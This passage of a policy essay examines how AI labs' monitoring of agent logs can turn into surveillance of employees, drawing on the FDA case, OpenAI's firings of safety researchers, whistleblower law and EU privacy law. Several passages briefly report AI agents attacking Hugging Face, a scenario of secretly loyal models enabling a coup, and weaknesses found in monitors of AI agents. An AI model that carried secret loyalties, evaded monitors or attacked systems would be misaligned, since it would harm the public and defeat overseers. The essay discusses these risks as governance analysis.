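The problem is probably worse in a lab than in foreign intelligence. Few Americans write to a surveillance target every day, but engineers may work with agents all day. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. An engineer who writes little code by hand spends much of the day giving instructions, so a complete log of the agents is nearly a complete log of the engineer's work. If the lab has strict rules for searching staff messages but none for searching agent logs, those rules will protect less and less of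 what its staff write.

The lab needs to keep the prompts, because if an agent erases a database, investigators need to know whether somebody told it to. They usually don't need to know who gave the instruction. The lab could therefore mask the names of users, colleagues and customers, as the NSA masks Americans' names in its reports, and reveal a name only when an investigator can't understand the event without it.

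Anthropic's review of its contractors' chats shows how easily a check on an AI system can become a search of people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use had turned off the filters and stopped the company from logging what they flagged. So Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts, using Claude Sonnet 5 to read everything people had typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure.

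Anthropic had a strong reason to look, since it needed to know whether anyone had sought help with a biological weapon. Its own staff may well have been doing legitimate safety research. But the review, which began with a fault in the company's filters, produced a list of conversations by identifiable groups of people, most of whom were not the contractors whose chats had prompted the review.

Labs also reuse staff conversations for research. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview using data from its employees' trial use of the model, because ordinary work might reveal behaviour that artificial tests miss. This is sensible, and researchers need the prompts to do it, but they rarely need to know which employees wrote them.

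### Reverse targeting

Section 702 prohibits reverse targeting, which means targeting a foreigner abroad when the real purpose is to collect the communications of a particular, known person in the United States. The NSA therefore could not use the valve buyer as a pretext for reading Laura's emails. The ban is hard to enforce because it depends on the NSA's purpose. The buyer may be a valid target, and the NSA would collect the same emails whether its analysts were interested in him or in her.

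A lab could do something similar with its agents if it requires outside approval before anyone searches an employee's messages but lets its agent safety team search agent logs freely. For example, a researcher named Nadia might quarrel with her manager about pay. He wants to dismiss her but has no grounds for searching her messages, so he asks the safety team to check agent 212, which only Nadia uses, for unsafe behaviour.

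The team searches three months of logs, which contain about 2,400 of Nadia's prompts. In nine of them, she told the agent to skip a slow test. The logs also include her request for help comparing two job offers, and a Slack thread in which she agreed with a colleague that the manager was incompetent. The thread is in the logs because the agent read it while looking for something else; nobody searched her Slack account. The manager tells human resources that Nadia bypasses safety checks, is hostile to her superiors and plans to leave.

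Each accusation against Nadia has some basis in the logs, but the case against her is misleading because nobody checked whether other researchers skip the same test. If 300 of them do, the lab should probably fix the test, and the nine prompts are no reason to single her out.

An auditor could tell that the real target was Nadia, not the agent. The manager chose agent 212 because she used it, not because of anything it had done. The team ignored every other agent running on the same model, although those agents would probably share any fault. The results went to human resources, which can discipline Nadia but can't repair an agent. The auditor could also ask whether the lab would have run the same search if someone else had been using agent 212.

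To prevent this, the lab could require the safety team to search by behaviour across all agents, with users' names masked. The team would then look for every agent that had skipped the test. Searching a single user's agent, or learning the name behind a code number, would require the same approval as searching that person's messages. A search for "agent 212" would count as a search for Nadia because she is its only user.

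Sometimes an investigation of an agent will properly lead to a person. If the monitor found that agent 212 had sent model weights to an outside server, and the log showed that Nadia had told it to, the lab would have good grounds to investigate her. It should record when it began to suspect Nadia, and get approval before searching the rest of her logs. It could shut down the agent without waiting for that approval.

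## How should monitoring treat whistleblowers, privileged messages and unrelated misconduct?

An employee who leaks a lab's documents to a rival can look almost the same to an AI monitor as one who reports the lab to a regulator. Both copy internal files and write to someone outside the company, and both probably hope that nobody notices. They differ in who receives the documents and why, but logs rarely record people's reasons. A monitor that is good at catching leaks to rivals will therefore often flag reports to regulators too, and may deliver a complaint to the managers it is about.

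This happened at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves medicines and medical devices.

### The FDA's monitoring of its scientists

From 2007, scientists at the FDA's medical devices centre complained that the agency was letting unsafe devices for detecting breast and colon cancer onto the market. They went to Congress, to President-elect Obama's transition team and to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. In March 2010 the New York Times described a confidential application by General Electric and quoted internal comments by one of the scientists, Robert Smith. On 16 April, General Electric's lawyers asked the FDA to investigate the leak. Six days later, the FDA had monitoring software installed on Smith's work laptop.

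#### What the software captured

The FDA used two programs. Spector took a screenshot every few seconds and recorded every keystroke, including passwords. EnCase copied the computer's hard drive and any personal memory stick plugged into it. According to the House Oversight Committee's joint staff report *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), the FDA also reconstructed files that employees had deleted from their memory sticks before using the sticks at work.

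The contractors who ran the software got one page of search terms. It listed "colonography", the format of the FDA's application numbers, and the names of six colleagues, because managers suspected Smith of ghostwriting their reports. These terms limited what the contractors looked for, but not what Spector recorded. Spector took a screenshot every five seconds, or 5,760 in an eight-hour day, and the contractors sorted through tens of thousands by hand.

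The screenshots included emails to congressional staff, messages to lawyers and draft whistleblower complaints with editing notes in the margins. In June 2010 the contractors sent the FDA a report that sorted people into "primary", "secondary" and "ancillary" subjects, with a separate category for the media. The ancillary subjects included a member of Congress. By the end of June the FDA was also monitoring four of Smith's colleagues, all of whom had been on the ghostwriting list. *In Vast Effort, F.D.A. Spied on E-Mails of Its Own Scientists* (Lichtblau and Shane, 2012) reports that the operation eventually identified 21 people who the agency thought were working together against it, including journalists and outside medical researchers.

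The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014) found no evidence that the FDA intended to capture messages to Congress, or that anyone had opened the keystroke logs. It concluded that the FDA captured those messages because its Spector monitoring software recorded nearly everything. The lack of bad intent did not protect the scientists, because their managers still learned whom they had been talking to.

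#### What the monitoring achieved

The FDA asked the inspector general to investigate the leaks, but he declined in May 2010 because the referral contained no evidence of a crime and whistleblower law might protect the disclosures. After a second request, he opened an investigation, but federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

The congressional staff concluded that the monitoring never identified who had given documents to the newspapers. The FDA did find what it considered unauthorised disclosures by email, and in 2011 it apologised to several companies for them. The FDA let Smith's appointment expire in July 2010. It also dismissed or declined to renew two of the other scientists and gave a third notice of removal, though it temporarily reappointed her in 2012.

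Smith and several colleagues sued in January 2012. That May, an FDA document-handling contractor put about 80,000 pages of the surveillance records on a public website for six days. The pages included companies' confidential information and the scientists' messages to Congress and to their own lawyers. Scott Shane of the New York Times told NPR (2012) that the contractor's mistake had made public the information the FDA was trying to protect. Also in May, according to the New York Times' *In Vast Effort, FDA Spied on E-Mails of Its Own Scientists*, the Office of Special Counsel found the scientists' medical claims strong enough to deserve a full investigation.

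#### Two official verdicts

The inspector general thought the FDA had good reason to worry about leaks, and the agency had warned staff each time they logged on that "there is no right of privacy in this system". But he mainly criticized the FDA for having no monitoring policy and for starting without asking its lawyers whether the plan was legal. He found no sign that officials had considered any other method.

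The congressional staff were harsher, calling the surveillance unlawful to the extent that it covered messages to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel. They also asked why the FDA had investigated a past leak by recording what people did next. A contractor answered that people usually leak through personal webmail, which leaves few traces to find later. That is a reasonable point about emails, but the FDA had other evidence. After an earlier leak, it had checked access logs to see who had opened the relevant files. That audit produced a lead without anyone reading a message, since Smith was the only person who had opened the files without a valid reason.

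In 2013 the FDA adopted an interim policy that requires monitoring to be narrow and to have senior approval, legal advice and a written justification. The inspector general was satisfied, but the congressional staff objected that officials could still read protected messages. They wanted the FDA to filter these messages out so that nobody kept or shared them.

The congressional staff had the better argument. Senior officials had approved the original monitoring, so requiring their approval would not have prevented it. Legal advice might have narrowed the monitoring, but software that captures the whole screen would still have recorded any letter to Congress displayed there. The Office of Special Counsel's 2012 guidance had a similar gap. The Office warned agencies against monitoring "specifically designed to target protected disclosures", but the FDA captured such disclosures without targeting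 them.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the incident.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a later Wall Street Journal report, says the inquiry followed a September news article about OpenAI's Astra model. According to that article, Astra's design improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages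 on the encrypted app Signal. Its security team reportedly called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their Signal chats.

The three deny breaking any rules, and Greenblatt has also denied the allegation. In a joint letter, they specifically deny being the source of the Astra article (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

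The fired employees also say OpenAI gave them different reasons, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang says she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.

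OpenAI says all three repeatedly violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, and shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

#### What is still unknown

OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't judge whether they justified dismissal. Nobody has publicly shown that any of the three researchers gave Greenblatt confidential designs, or identified who spoke to the press about Astra. It is also unclear whether the researchers agreed to show their chats, what the chats contained, and whether OpenAI used its reported leak-search tool. The accusation could be true even if OpenAI was glad to lose three persistent critics.

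Some of the evidence described so far is ambiguous. Someone hiding a leak might use disappearing messages, but so might an innocent researcher who cares about security. The record of Wang opening an executive's inbox would look damning without her request to IT. A lab that deletes old records should therefore keep those that could clear someone it is investigating.

The reported phone request also shows how an investigation can spread beyond the workplace. A lab can't read Signal messages from its own network, so it has to ask for the phone, which also holds messages to the employee's family, doctor and perhaps lawyer. An employee who might be fired for refusing isn't really free to refuse. If a lab has to ask at all, it could limit the request to messages exchanged with one named person between two dates, and have someone outside the company check them.

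OpenAI faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. By his account, which thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8*, he had removed the confidential parts, and the only line OpenAI pointed to was about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

In their letter, the three researchers say abrupt dismissals like theirs are making colleagues afraid to speak. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI was right to make them. Staff who don't know what the three did can't tell which conversations are safe, so cautious staff will avoid all of them. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that labs currently decide how much outsiders hear when something goes wrong. If so, the public depends heavily on employees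 who are willing to talk.

### Which reports does the law protect?

Several US laws protect some AI workers who report dangers. They differ in whom they cover and what a worker may report, and they all specify who may receive the report.

| Law | Who is covered | Subject of the report | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff of frontier AI developers who assess or manage critical safety risks | A catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or certain colleagues who can investigate |
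| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California generally | A suspected violation of law | Government agencies, managers, or colleagues who can investigate |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | A possible violation of securities law | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone who would otherwise be liable for revealing a trade secret | A suspected violation of law | An official or a lawyer, in confidence |
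| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in 2025 | Employees and contractors | An AI security flaw, a violation of federal law, or a failure to deal with a serious danger | Federal agencies, Congress or managers |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the only one of the four existing laws written for AI companies. It prohibits frontier developers from punishing covered staff for a protected report or adopting policies that prevent one. But it defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

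The engineer who drafted a complaint to a regulator about skipped safety tests might qualify for protection another way. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so skipping a promised test could violate the law. If the engineer's job has nothing to do with managing safety risks, SB 53's protection doesn't apply, but section 1102.5 probably does.

An SEC rule prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule doesn't cover a report merely because it says a model is dangerous, but it might cover a report that the company misled investors about the danger. A lab would probably break the rule if its monitor blocked an email making such a report. It is less clear whether the lab would break it if the monitor read the email and let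 it through.

The federal bill would fill some of the gaps. It would protect someone who reports a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" even if the company has broken no law. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal a model, which some OpenAI staff reportedly complained about for years.

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who takes a safety concern to a journalist or an independent researcher. They would probably not have helped if one of the OpenAI researchers had given Greenblatt confidential designs out of a sincere fear about safety. The FDA's scientists had more protection, because courts have read the federal Whistleblower Protection Act to cover disclosures to the press unless another law specifically prohibits them.

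#### How a monitor can undermine a legal right

SB 53 requires the largest developers to let covered staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. An AI monitor that records what people type could capture a report as it is being drafted and reveal who wrote it. Even if the lab never looked at those records, employees would have to trust that it hadn't.

A lab could program its monitor to check the recipient's address first and discard its copy, unread, of any message to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or the lab's own anonymous channel. A thief would have trouble exploiting this exemption, because sending stolen code to these recipients wouldn't deliver it to a rival. The monitor could still check attachments against digital fingerprints of the model weights, because no safety complaint needs to include the weights.

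This protects only messages whose destination is known. The FDA captured complaints while the scientists were still writing them, and an unaddressed draft looks the same whether its author plans to send it to a senator or a newspaper. If the monitor flags such a draft, the lab should at least send it to someone who doesn't report to the people the draft criticises. Messages to journalists are harder still, because a lab can't exempt them all without giving up on stopping leaks to the press. But it could investigate only leaks that endanger security, not those that merely embarrass it.

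Keeping these reports away from managers also benefits the lab. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The lab will find it much harder to show that the report played no part if the manager read it in a monitoring alert than if the manager never saw it.

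### Messages with lawyers

Employees considering reporting their employer often talk to a lawyer first. US law generally keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of court so that people can ask for legal advice candidly. In a lab, many such messages belong to the company because its lawyers write them on its behalf. An employee's messages to a personal lawyer don't belong to the company in this way, which matters most when they discuss suing the lab.

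Prosecutors face a similar problem when they seize a suspect's emails. They often use a filter team, also called a taint team, of government lawyers and agents with no other role in the case. The filter team reads the potentially privileged messages, sets aside the protected ones and gives the rest to the investigators. The investigation can then continue without revealing the defence's strategy to the people who could use it.

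Critics object that the filter team works for the same government as the investigators. In a 2006 case, *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, the Sixth Circuit refused to let a filter team do the first review of documents the government had not yet obtained. The judges worried that government lawyers would make mistakes and might take a narrow view of privilege. They cited the prosecution of the Panamanian ruler Manuel Noriega, in which a filter team gave investigators recordings of his conversations with lawyers.

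In 2019 the Fourth Circuit stopped a filter team from reviewing about 52,000 emails seized from a Baltimore lawyer. Almost none of them concerned the one client under investigation, so the team would have read confidential messages from many people who weren't suspected of anything. The judges also held that deciding what is privileged is a court's job.

The Eleventh Circuit was more accepting in 2021, approving a procedure that let the people claiming privilege review the material before the filter team did. So filter teams are still lawful in many cases, but courts trust them more when someone outside the government has a role in the process.

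A lab's in-house lawyers would make a worse filter team than most prosecutors' offices could provide, because they represent the lab and might have to defend it against the employee whose messages they were reading. The lab could instead hire an outside lawyer who does no other work for it. Letting the employee review the messages first would be fairer, but it would also warn a suspected thief. As a compromise, software could discard messages to known law firms unread and send only doubtful cases to the outside lawyer. The software would miss some lawyers who use personal addresses, so reviewers would still need a rule to stop reading once they realise a correspondent is a lawyer.

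Monitoring can also weaken the privilege itself. When an employee emails a lawyer from a work account, courts often ask whether the employee could reasonably have expected confidentiality. Under *Asia Global Crossing*, a 2005 bankruptcy court decision that other courts often follow, the answer depends partly on whether the employer monitors email and whether employees know it. A lab that tells its staff about its monitor may therefore weaken their legal protection. The lab could promise in writing never to argue that monitoring had ended the privilege, but that promise wouldn't bind anyone else who wanted the messages.

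### Misconduct found by chance

A reviewer checking a suspicious file transfer may discover that the employee is padding expense claims, harassing a colleague or looking for another job. The lab could let reviewers pass on such findings if an independent person approves, as Title III does in part, or prohibit any use of findings unrelated to a written list of threats.

Title III lets police share evidence of another crime with other officers, but prosecutors can use it in testimony only if a judge confirms that the interception was otherwise lawful. Congress wanted the judge to check that police hadn't obtained a wiretap for one crime as a pretext for investigating another. The check can be weak. In *United States v. Tortorello* (1973), the Second Circuit held that a judge implicitly approves the use of that evidence by extending a wiretap after reading about the other crime in the application.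 FISA is looser still because it lets agencies pass evidence of any crime to law enforcement.

The best argument for the Title III approach is that ignoring serious wrongdoing harms its victims. If a reviewer reads a message in which a manager threatens to assault an employee, few people would want the reviewer to say nothing. A lab may also have a legal duty to act on harassment it knows about. An independent approver could let the lab use serious findings but not trivial ones.

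Without a ban, most staff could reasonably come to see the monitor as a disciplinary system. In the earlier example of a 4,000-person lab, reviewers examine about 480 false flags a year. If one in 20 of those revealed some minor misconduct, the monitor would get 24 people into trouble each year while catching fewer than two malicious insiders. A ban also removes the incentive to search logs on a pretext. Nadia's manager, who used an agent's logs to build a case against her, would have had no reason to ask for them if human resources couldn't use what they contained.

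The FDA's experience supports the ban. The agency began monitoring to find a leak and to catch ghostwriting. The ghostwriting concern was an ordinary staffing complaint, but it led to six more names on the contractors' page. An approver would have struggled to spot the problem, because the managers could give a plausible reason for each name.

A total ban would go too far, however, because it would cover the threatened assault. A lab could make an exception for credible threats of serious physical harm and require someone outside the security team to approve each use. It should also let accused employees use anything in the records that helps them. For most other misconduct, including padded expenses and harassment without threats, the lab would rely on complaints, audits and witnesses, as employers did before they had this kind of monitoring. Some offenders would escape punishment. The ban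 should not protect executives who falsify safety tests, so the lab's list of threats has to include sabotage by the people in charge.

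## Which laws bind a private lab, and who could enforce its own rules?

Some limits on workplace monitoring are already law, especially in Europe. In the United States, though, a lab that tells its staff about the monitor may read almost everything on its own systems, so most of the rules it borrowed from Title III or FISA would be voluntary. It could forbid its security team to report padded expenses, for example, and lift the ban a year later. Someone other than the managers who made the rules would have to enforce them.

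### US law

Title III's ban on private bugging also covers companies that intercept calls or emails, and victims can sue. But one party's consent makes an interception legal under federal law, and employers usually get it by having new staff sign a monitoring policy. A company that runs its own email system may also intercept messages when necessary to provide the service or protect its property.

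In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), the Eleventh Circuit held that an employee had consented only to the monitoring described in her employer's policy. The employer had told its telephone sales staff that it would monitor sales calls, but would listen to personal calls only long enough to recognise them as personal. A supervisor then listened as Carmie Watkins told a friend about a job interview elsewhere. The court held that the supervisor had to stop listening once it was clear the call was personal. This is close to a minimization rule for a private employer, but a lab could weaken it by writing a broader policy.

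The people who write to a lab's employees haven't signed any consent to monitoring. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording, so a lab there takes a bigger legal risk by recording phone calls than by scanning stored email.

The Stored Communications Act bans unauthorised access to stored messages but exempts the company that provides the service. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an insurer feared that one of its agents was revealing secrets to competitors and searched his email on its own server. The Third Circuit found no violation. But in 2008 a New York federal court ruled against a fitness company that had used a former employee's saved password to read his personal Hotmail account. Protection under the Act therefore depends more on who provides the email service than on how private the message is.

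California also restricts employers' requests for employees' personal social media, which its Labor Code defines broadly enough to include text messages. An employer may still ask for material it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, but may use it only for that investigation or a related proceeding. OpenAI's reported request to see three researchers' Signal chats may well have met the relevance test, but the company could not lawfully have used the chats to learn who else was unhappy.

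#### Pay, unions and notice

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who discuss pay or working conditions together, even without a union. It probably covers the engineer's angry exchange with a colleague about bonuses. An employer may not spy on such activity or give staff the impression that it does. A general security scan that happens to include the exchange is probably lawful, but instructing the monitor to look for "complaints about pay" probably isn't. The Act excludes supervisors, who include many of a lab's senior staff. In 2022 the labour board's general counsel proposed a broader presumption against intrusive monitoring, but her successor withdrew the proposal in 2025.

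New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. New York employers must get a written acknowledgment from each new employee, and the maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $3,000 for a third. These laws do little to limit the monitoring itself.

California's privacy statute goes further, and it matters most because several leading labs are based there. Since 2023 it has fully covered employees of large companies. An employer must disclose what data it collects, why, and how long it will keep the data, and must use the data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose. Under regulations in force since January 2026, a company must also assess the risks in writing before it starts using software to infer an employee's reliability or behaviour from systematic observation. Companies that were already using such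 software have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

Further California rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027 and cover suspension and dismissal. They apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so they probably wouldn't cover a lab whose human reviewers make the decisions themselves, but they might if the reviewers approve whatever the monitor recommends.

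### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has its own minimization rules. An employer may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. The employer can rarely rely on consent, because regulators doubt that an employee can freely refuse. Instead, it usually has to show a legitimate interest, such as preventing theft, that outweighs the intrusion.

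Hamburg's data protection authority enforced these rules in 2020 when it fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. Up to 50 managers could read some of the notes. Staff found out when a configuration error made the notes visible across the company for several hours. An AI monitor's summaries could become a similar collection even if no manager wrote any notes.

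#### *Bărbulescu v. Romania*

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week. It then confronted him with a 45-page transcript, which included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life, and dismissed him.

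In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by eleven votes to six, that the Romanian courts had failed to protect the privacy of Bărbulescu, an employee whose company had read his messages. He knew the company banned personal use of its computers, but apparently nobody had told him beforehand that it might read what he wrote. The Court listed what national judges should check, including whether the employer gave notice, whether it read the content or only recorded the traffic, whether it had a good reason, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. It added that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". Bărbulescu received his legal costs but no damages.

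The Court doesn't always require notice. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it accepted ten days of hidden filming at a supermarket whose manager reasonably suspected serious theft. A lab could argue by analogy for secretly monitoring one engineer after finding evidence of a stolen file. Secretly reading every employee's messages in case one of them was a thief would be much harder to justify.

#### Works councils and the AI Act

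In Germany, a works council must agree before an employer introduces technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so a coding agent that records who typed which prompt could well count. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. Staff have this power only where they have elected a council.

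Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Using AI to find "disengaged" staff, as the intelligence industry has suggested, would be risky in Europe, especially if the software judged them by voice or facial expression. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, so it might not apply to software that reads only text.

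The Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk. Employers using such AI will have to tell affected workers and their representatives beforehand, and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Employers will also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A lab that deletes everything about a cleared message the same day would need to check which of its records this logging rule covers.

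A San Francisco lab with a Munich office has to negotiate with a works council only in Munich. The law doesn't require it to extend the same rules to everyone, though it might find that simpler than running two monitors.

### What a company can't copy

Under Title III, an officer who wants a wiretap needs a judge's approval. A lab can require a second signature for monitoring, but its head of security, general counsel and head of human resources usually all report, directly or indirectly, to the same chief executive, so the second signer would not be as independent as a judge.

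A lab would also struggle to copy the suppression of evidence. It could promise that human resources won't use anything from an unapproved search, but US employers can dismiss most staff without giving a reason, so a manager who has read the material can act on it without saying so. Federal law keeps illegally intercepted phone calls out of civil cases, but that rule doesn't cover email. German employees have somewhat better protection. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court refused to let a company use data from a hidden keystroke recorder to justify dismissing a web developer, because the company had installed the program without a specific suspicion.

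FISA's minimization rules protect Americans who have not consented to the use of their information. A lab that copied this wording would leave nearly all its staff unprotected, because they consented when they signed their contracts. Someone who has moved countries for a job, and whose visa depends on it, can't easily refuse. The lab's rules therefore have to protect staff whether or not they have consented.

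### When the executives are the threat

Surveillance law is based on the assumption that the people running the surveillance are trying to protect the public, even if they sometimes break the rules. A lab can't safely assume this about its executives. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that leaders of AI projects are among the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize power illegally.

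Today, a chief executive who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would need help from employees, any of whom could refuse or tell someone. Forethought worries that AI systems loyal to the executive could replace those employees. The executive could then order these systems to build the same loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until secretly loyal systems were working inside the armed forces. Its proposed defences include auditing models for secret loyalties and making information security "robust against senior executives".

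The full scenario remains speculative because it requires AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, widely deployed in governments or armies. But a much smaller abuse would already be possible, because AI writes most of the code at leading labs, and an executive who could tell agents to alter training data would need fewer people to cooperate than a few years ago.

An AI monitor might detect such an order, but a chief executive who controls the monitor could exempt his own account. He could also ask it which employees were most likely to object, then move them to other projects. Installing a powerful monitor under the chief executive's control may therefore reduce the danger of theft but increase the danger of a takeover.

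The best protection is to monitor what executives do to the models and security systems, and to send the alerts to someone the executives can't fire. The monitor would report an executive who copied weights, changed training data or edited the monitor's own instructions. It wouldn't need to read executives' messages about a merger or a colleague's salary. Exempting their messages would do much less harm than exempting their actions, though labs will be tempted to exempt both because the messages contain legal advice and business secrets.

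Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It puts more trust in safeguards that one person can't remove, such as government oversight.

### Who inside or outside the lab could enforce the rules?

#### A board committee

Within the company, only the board can dismiss the chief executive. A committee of directors who don't work for the lab could approve the monitoring rules, receive alerts about executives and order the security team to delete data it shouldn't have kept.

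Directors may hesitate to use that power. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Directors also meet only occasionally and get most of their information from the managers they supervise, so a committee would need its own source, such as an assessor who reports to it directly.

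#### Staff representatives

Employees have the strongest reason to want the limits enforced, and they may hear rumours of misuse before any director does. A union could bargain over monitoring, since the US labour board requires employers to negotiate over hidden workplace cameras.

A lab without a union might set up a staff committee instead, but this can be illegal because federal law bans employers from dominating a labour organisation. In *Electromation* (1992), the labour board applied the ban to committees that a company had created to discuss matters such as pay and attendance with management. The board has been more tolerant of committees with real authority to make decisions. A lab may therefore face less legal risk if it gives its staff committee a veto over certain searches than if it asks the committee for advice.

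Representatives also need protection from dismissal. German law makes it very hard to dismiss a works council member, but a representative at a US lab could lose their job for asking awkward questions unless a contract or labour law protected them. Representatives shouldn't routinely read flagged messages, because few employees would want an elected colleague to learn that they are ill. They could check approvals and totals, and hear complaints. A lab could also write its rules into employment contracts so that employees could enforce them in court or arbitration.

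#### Regulators

A regulator can demand records from an unwilling lab. California's privacy agency can audit companies, and European authorities can order an employer to stop using a monitor. But these regulators enforce the law, and a lab's voluntary promises may go much further than the law requires. California could close this gap by requiring labs to publish their monitoring rules and follow them, as SB 53 already does for safety frameworks.

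Regulators depend heavily on complaints, and employees can't complain about a search they don't know about. Routine government access to a lab's monitoring records is also risky, because the government could search them for staff who had criticised it. A regulator should therefore see individual messages only when it is investigating a specific complaint.

### Outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently let outside safety researchers work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The fullest account of the terms is in a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk team has. The exclusions include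 customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may say what access it had and whether it thought the redactions were justified. METR (2026) had already assessed redactions in a March review of an Anthropic report. It judged each of the five reasonable, but would have labelled one differently.

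OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access doesn't meet that description.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
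| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in agreed categories | Confidential information, including evidence | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
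| Announced role in checking staff monitoring | None | None | None |

#### Do the assessors check how staff are monitored?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that its assessors will check how it monitors employees. METR's work at Anthropic covers the risks from Anthropic's models, safety incidents and how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's announcement mentions "monitoring systems", but these monitor AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of study, all about whether models subvert the controls on them. METR has also helped test both companies' internal monitors and found new weaknesses each time, but those tests also concerned AI agents.

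Assessors with this much access could still check staff monitoring if a lab asked them to. They could read the monitor's instructions, compare searches with approvals and check whether the lab had deleted what it promised to. This might be easier than their current work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders are ready to "verify" or "audit" safety claims, because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. But if the software logs every search, assessors could determine from the records whether a manager searched an engineer's messages without approval.

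#### Would their reports be any use?

Some evidence suggests that inside access reveals things a lab's public documents don't. In October METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, including examples of worrying model behaviour that Anthropic had removed from the public version. 春夏冬 reports that these examples convinced METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public information suggested. METR wrote the review under older terms, which let Anthropic veto it, but Anthropic made no redactions.

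The next report was less open, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR could publish its conclusions, but readers have to trust many of them without seeing the evidence.

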